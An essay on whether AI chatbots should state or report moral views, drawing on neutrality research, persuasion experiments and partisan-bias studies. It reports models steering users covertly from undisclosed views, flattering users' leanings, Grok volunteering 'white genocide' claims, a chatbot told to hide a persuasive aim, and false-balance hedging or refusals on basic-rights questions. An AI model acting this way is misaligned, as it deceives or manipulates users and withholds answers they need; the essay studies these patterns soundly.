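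A base model may also be near the centre for a different reason than a neutral chat model. If it calls the shelter closure cruel in half its texts and necessary in the other half, its average position is neutral, although every text takes a side. A chat model that declines to answer has the same average. Researchers can only tell the two apart by reading what they write, and none of these three comparisons had base models write freely about a moral question.

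Some models released as "base" may already have been trained on some instruction data. Bladon and Bent suspect this of GLM 4's base model and left it out of their conclusion that base models are close to neutral. It had much stronger preferences between countries than the other base models, and post-training weakened those preferences.

### How newsroom norms could still get in

Someone who suspects that the habit comes from journalism can accept all of this and reply that the people who write developers' policies learned the idea of balance from the newspapers and encyclopedias they grew up reading. OpenAI's first Model Spec resembles Wikipedia's neutrality rule in substance and wording. If this is right, the newsroom's norms reached the models through people, and removing news from the pretraining corpus would make little difference.

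The people who rate answers could bring in the same norms without anybody writing them down. In the Pew poll, 76 percent of American adults wanted journalists always to give every side equal coverage. Suppose that raters feel the same way about chatbots and choose the balanced answer over the one-sided answer 76 percent of the time. A common method of post-training turns those choices into a reward and then raises the odds of the preferred kind of answer according to

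new odds = old odds × (0.76 / 0.24)^(1/β),

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If the model originally balanced 5 percent of its answers and β is 0.25, the new odds are

(5 / 95) × (0.76 / 0.24)⁴ ≈ 5.3,

or about 84 percent balanced answers. The figures other than the poll result are invented, but they show how training can turn a majority preference among raters into something close to a rule.

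The argument is weakest in its assumption about raters. Pew asked about journalists, and people may want something different from a chatbot talking only to them. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that raters tend to prefer answers that match a user's own views, which would reward models for taking the user's side. The public also influences models in some more deliberate ways. OpenAI had about 1,000 people review its models' behaviour and comment on proposed rules, and it changed some of the Spec in response, though it acknowledged that the group did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

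Text written by other chat models could also spread the habit. Developers often train a new model on example answers written by an older one. If the older model often answered "it depends on your values", the new one may learn to do the same, even if its developer has no policy on moral questions. Chatbot answers in web text can have the same effect during pretraining, so a base model from 2026 might balance views because another developer's post-training taught an earlier model to do so.

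Newer base models may have picked up the habit from chatbot answers in their training data, which complicates the comparison of base and chat models. A base model trained entirely on text from before ChatGPT's release would largely avoid this problem, because its data would include decades of newspapers and very few chatbot answers. If it attributed moral judgements to others when answering ordinary questions, the habit probably came from human writing. If only newer base models did so, it more likely came from other chatbots.

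## Whether a model should take moral positions or report them

A developer can train a model to call the Millbrook closure cruel, or to report that charities call it cruel and the minister calls it necessary. The choice affects many conversations, because people increasingly rely on language models for moral advice, as Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) note in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. The Stanford political economist Andrew Hall estimates in *AI's Political Architecture*, an article in the newsletter Free Systems, that one in five Americans already asks ChatGPT about politics.

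### The case for reporting views

A columnist who calls the closure cruel reaches the readers of one newspaper, but a popular chatbot gives much the same verdict to everyone who asks. Those conversations are private, so a mistaken moral view can reach many people before anyone argues against it.

The company that made the chatbot has no special authority on such questions either, and reasonable people answer them differently. *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* argues that when a moral question has no known correct answer, the main danger is that a model steers people to a conclusion instead of helping them form their own. It proposes that models mirror society by reflecting the views of a suitable population. Somebody would still have to choose that population, and Millbrook's taxpayers might answer differently from the people who sleep in its shelter.

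Chatbots can also change people's minds, though how much depends on the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it. With some users, it argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to every adult, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, those users' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations.

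One reason for the small effect was that 40 percent of the people in the covert group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. If those people didn't change their minds at all, the average effect on the others was

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057

standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks therefore seem to matter little. But somebody who asks whether the closure is cruel has started a conversation about it, which is closer to the open condition. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers had told that chatbot to persuade, and a model that simply gives its view when asked might have less influence.

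### Eight approximations of neutrality

Some researchers doubt that a model can avoid taking sides. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance, and that the middle of the political spectrum is also a political position. Saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. Developers also train models on text and ratings from people who have political views. Even a model that is neutral on average can be biased in a particular answer.

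These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but Fisher and colleagues agree with the philosopher Joseph Raz that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Whether silence helps one side also depends on the case. Funding for the Millbrook shelter will end unless somebody intervenes, so silence helps the minister. In a referendum between two evenly matched campaigns, it is hard to say whom silence would help.

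They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. The table applies each to the question of whether closing the shelter is cruel.

| Technique | What a model or developer would do | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to discuss the closure | Users may miss information they need |
| Avoidance | Say only that funding ends on 1 March | A bare fact can sound like approval |
| Reasonable pluralism | Give the arguments on each side | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
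| Output transparency | Call the closure cruel, and label the answer as one-sided | The answer can still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | Give the minister and the volunteer the same answer | It ignores what each of them needs |
| Reflective neutrality | Adopt the view of whoever is asking | It reinforces what people already believe |
| System transparency | Publish the model's known leanings | The leanings remain |
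| Neutrality through diversity | Leave other companies' models to disagree | Users may get contradictory answers |

A newspaper editor probably wouldn't call all of these techniques neutral. Output transparency resembles publishing a column labelled "Opinion", and reflective neutrality is close to flattery. Fisher and colleagues would choose a technique according to the question, with direct answers about voting procedures and universal rights, and either several views or one labelled view on matters of political opinion.

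### An answer that both camps accept

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) offers a way to choose between answers that present several views. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, would show each answer to people on both sides of a dispute and ask whether it fairly represents their view alongside other views. The model should give the answer with "maximum equal approval", meaning that both sides approve of it at the same rate and that this rate is as high as possible.

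Suppose that critics and supporters of the Millbrook closure judge three drafts:

- a draft that mostly makes the critics' case wins the approval of 80 percent of critics and 40 percent of supporters;
- a draft with the best arguments from both camps wins 65 and 63 percent;
- a vague draft about difficult trade-offs wins 50 and 50 percent.

Taken literally, the demand for equal shares would select the vague draft. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, have a more precise rule that avoids this. It starts by removing any draft that another draft beats with one camp without doing worse with the other. The vague draft goes, because 65 and 63 are both higher than 50. The critics' draft stays, because no other draft does as well with critics. The rule then picks the remaining draft with the smallest gap:

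|80 − 40| = 40 and |65 − 63| = 2,

so the model should give the arguments from both camps.

The rule can greatly reduce one camp's approval in order to raise the other's slightly. If a fourth draft won over 90 percent of critics and 62 percent of supporters, a developer following the rule would still choose the draft with 65 and 63, lowering approval by 25 points among critics to raise it by one among supporters. Stray and colleagues could reply that with enough drafts to choose from, a developer should find one that wins over more than 65 percent of each camp.

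In a test of this idea, 7,434 people rated whether they approved of answers on 20 American disputes about values, from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"). An answer with one short paragraph from each side scored 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side. Answers written for one side scored about 0.75 with that side and under 0.5 with the other. Most people therefore approved of the balanced answer almost as much as one that took their side. But on abortion, conservatives rated the balanced answer 26 percent lower than one that took their side. One participant who opposed school vouchers objected that there "are not two sides of this coin".

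The rule is hardest to defend when one camp rejects a basic right. In a country where some people want to stop a religious minority from owning property, a plain defence of the minority's right might win approval from 95 percent of the right's supporters and 5 percent of its opponents. A text giving both cases might win approval from 55 percent of supporters and 60 percent of opponents. The rule favours the second text, and would do so even if opponents were only 5 percent of the population, because it gives each camp equal weight whatever its size.

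Stray argues that only significant positions should count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that guarantees representation to any sufficiently united group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population, where *k* is the number of sides. With five sides, the threshold is 20 percent, so the method would not guarantee a hearing to a smaller group that wants to take away a minority's rights. It also would not have guaranteed one to the few Americans who approved of interracial marriage in 1958, because the threshold is the same for groups that want to extend a right and groups that want to take one away.

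Stray also defends the rule by appealing to the equal dignity of the people who hold the views, whatever the views are worth. He adds that factions excluded from democratic debate may turn against democracy. That is a good reason to let the minority's opponents speak, and perhaps to explain their view to anyone who asks about it. It is a weaker reason for a model to treat the right as an open question, because the argument from equal dignity would then protect a proposal to deny others equal dignity. Stray and colleagues accept some exceptions, such as incitement to violence, and Stray sees nothing wrong with building moral commitments into AI systems.

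### What users' ratings can justify

In a study published in 2025, Hall, his Stanford colleague Justin Grimmer and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College had already asked users to judge models' answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed people pairs of answers without naming the models, and asked whether one, both or neither was biased, and in which direction. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people, or 18 per person.

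Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. People perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that OpenAI's o3 leaned towards the Democrats on 27 topics and neither way on three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned towards the Democrats on six, the Republicans on three and neither way on 21.

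The researchers also instructed models to be neutral. The new answers contained more words such as "complex" and "balance", and people found them less slanted and better. When the researchers repeated the study in late summer 2025, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality if people had rated them as unslanted.

That last result alone doesn't show that people want neutrality, because they may call an answer unslanted simply because they like it. Stray and colleagues found that ratings of approval, fairness and bias are correlated, as they would be if people had one general reaction to an answer. The experiment with the neutral instruction is better evidence, since the researchers changed the answers.

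Ratings like these can justify a claim about whether people trust a model. If members of both parties think it leans left, its developer can't dismiss the complaint as partisan. But the ratings can't show that an answer is correct or that a moral question is open. In February 2024, somebody asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each individual to decide. Hall uses this as an example of neutrality gone wrong. He told Harrison that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant.

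### The case for taking positions

Giving both sides of a question about basic rights can misstate how much people agree. This moral false balance was common in some older models. Fisher and colleagues turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 48 questions and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views in 69 percent of its answers and avoided the question in another 17 percent. GPT-4o answered directly 65 percent of the time. Javed and colleagues found far less hedging in newer models, though they worded and scored their questions differently.

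A defender of reporting can answer that a model should describe the agreement accurately. A model can say "Almost every government has accepted that slavery is wrong" without misleading anyone or taking a moral position. But a person who asks whether slavery was wrong hasn't asked what others think, and might reasonably wonder why the model won't answer.

Another argument is that silence helps those who gain from doubt. A public relations plan against climate science, leaked in 1998, relied on this, as does a minister who only needs a scandal to stay "controversial" until the vote. The reply is that when a model gives opinions, whoever trains it benefits. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. A rule against volunteering opinions would not have stopped a determined company, but it would have made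 the behaviour easier to recognise as a violation.

The best argument for models taking positions openly is that they may push their views anyway. Jay Rosen said much the same about reporters who deny having a standpoint. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 220 questions with no agreed answer. They first made each model choose a side. In new conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side or to help a user who was leaning one way.

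All six models could argue for either side on request with hardly any trace of which side they had chosen themselves. But when helping a user who disagreed with their chosen side, they criticised only the user's position in 46 percent of replies, compared with 16 percent when the user agreed. Some of this criticism is therefore ordinary testing of an idea, but much of it depends on the model's own side. In two of the three models whose internal activity the researchers could alter, reversing a signal of disagreement with the user also reversed the advice.

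In 85 percent of all these critical replies, the model did not mention that it had a view. Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering, but that term is too strong for some of the replies. Grok gave a verdict in nearly every reply but hardly ever described it as its own opinion. A columnist who writes "The policy is cruel" doesn't add "in my view" either, and readers still know her opinion. But Grok gave only about a fifth of the critical replies, and about 80 percent of the rest also didn't mention a view.

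Disclosure can weaken a model's influence if it is specific. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot had no label, and by 13.1 when a label said it was an AI. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and to hide that aim, support rose by 6.3. Leaving people to notice bias themselves may do less. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people who correctly detected a model's bias were not significantly less affected by it.

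Warnings about political bias can also make people distrust good information. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT discussed economic misconceptions with 2,144 Americans. ChatGPT was less persuasive after researchers warned people that its training data favoured the other party, even though it was defending views that most economists hold.

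A harder problem for disclosure is that a model may have no stable position. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) reports that many models change their verdict when asked whether a hospital "should not" override a patient's refusal instead of whether it "should". In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model trained with rewards for good moral arguments gave verdicts more readily, but it also accepted users' framing more often and got worse at identifying the morals of fables.

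Pradhan and colleagues found that Muse Glimmer and Claude Sonnet 5 each declined to give a verdict in about 88 percent of their replies on public policy. When the researchers forced them to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of the questions and Sonnet on 4 percent. Honest answers from Muse would therefore have to disclose that it leans one way, but it would be misleading for Sonnet to give a firm opinion.

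### Slavery, abortion and a certified election

Taking moral positions and following Stray's rule now both lead to the answer that slavery was wrong. Stray's rule does so because he treats a question without a real debate as having a consensus answer. The two approaches would have led to different answers in the United States of 1850, where surveyors would have found two large camps and could hardly have asked enslaved people freely. Stray's rule would then have produced a balanced answer to a question that didn't warrant one. A model that took positions would have done better only if its developer opposed slavery, and many wealthy Americans of the time did not.

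The case for reporting moral positions is much stronger when the question is whether abortion should be legal. Americans disagree about it, so a balanced answer doesn't misrepresent public opinion. A verdict from a model would give one side a powerful advocate without giving the other side a reason to change its mind. Still, many conservatives disliked balanced answers because they included the other side's case at all. A pregnant woman who asks what she should do is asking about her own decision, so a summary of the national debate would be a poor reply.

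Who won a certified election is a question of fact, so a model that names the winner takes no moral position. Approval is a bad way to choose an answer to such a question. If "Smith won" satisfied 97 percent of Smith's voters and 25 percent of her opponent's, while "Officials declared Smith the winner, but many dispute it" satisfied 60 and 62 percent, Stray's rule would pick the evasive answer. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem in their study by leaving out purely factual questions. They expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would lead the rule to favour accurate answers, but they have not tested this. A model should name the winner and say who certified the result and what any court found. If it adds that many people doubt the result, it should present this only as a fact about what those people believe.

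### Where the newsroom comparison fails

A newspaper can keep opinions out of its news stories partly because it prints them elsewhere. Readers who want to know whether a decision in the news is cruel can turn to the editorial, a column and the letters that dispute them, or buy another paper. An assistant has no opinion page, so if it followed Wesley Lowery's demand that reporters tell hard truths plainly, it would have to do so in the same answers that are supposed to be neutral.

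From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed American broadcasters, but not newspapers, to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, partly because there were few frequencies to share. Critics thought it led many stations to avoid controversy. There is no such physical limit on the number of chatbots, so competition could eventually produce a variety of views. It had not done so by the time of the 2025 study, in which people saw nearly all the models as leaning the same way. Competition could also leave each person with an assistant that agrees with her. On public policy, three of the six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested already mostly followed the user's lean.

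People also ask assistants for advice on their own moral problems, which they don't ask of reporters. Suppose a volunteer at the Millbrook shelter discovers that the manager is stealing donations, and asks whether she should report it despite having signed a confidentiality agreement. It wouldn't help to tell her that critics would call silence cowardly and supporters would call it loyal. A good assistant would ask what evidence she has, explain the risks and any legal protection, and say what it thinks she should do and why, so that she could disagree. Pradhan and colleagues found that models' own views influenced their replies more than four times as strongly on moral dilemmas as on public policy. Companies publish tests of political bias, but the researchers found no comparable test for moral advice.
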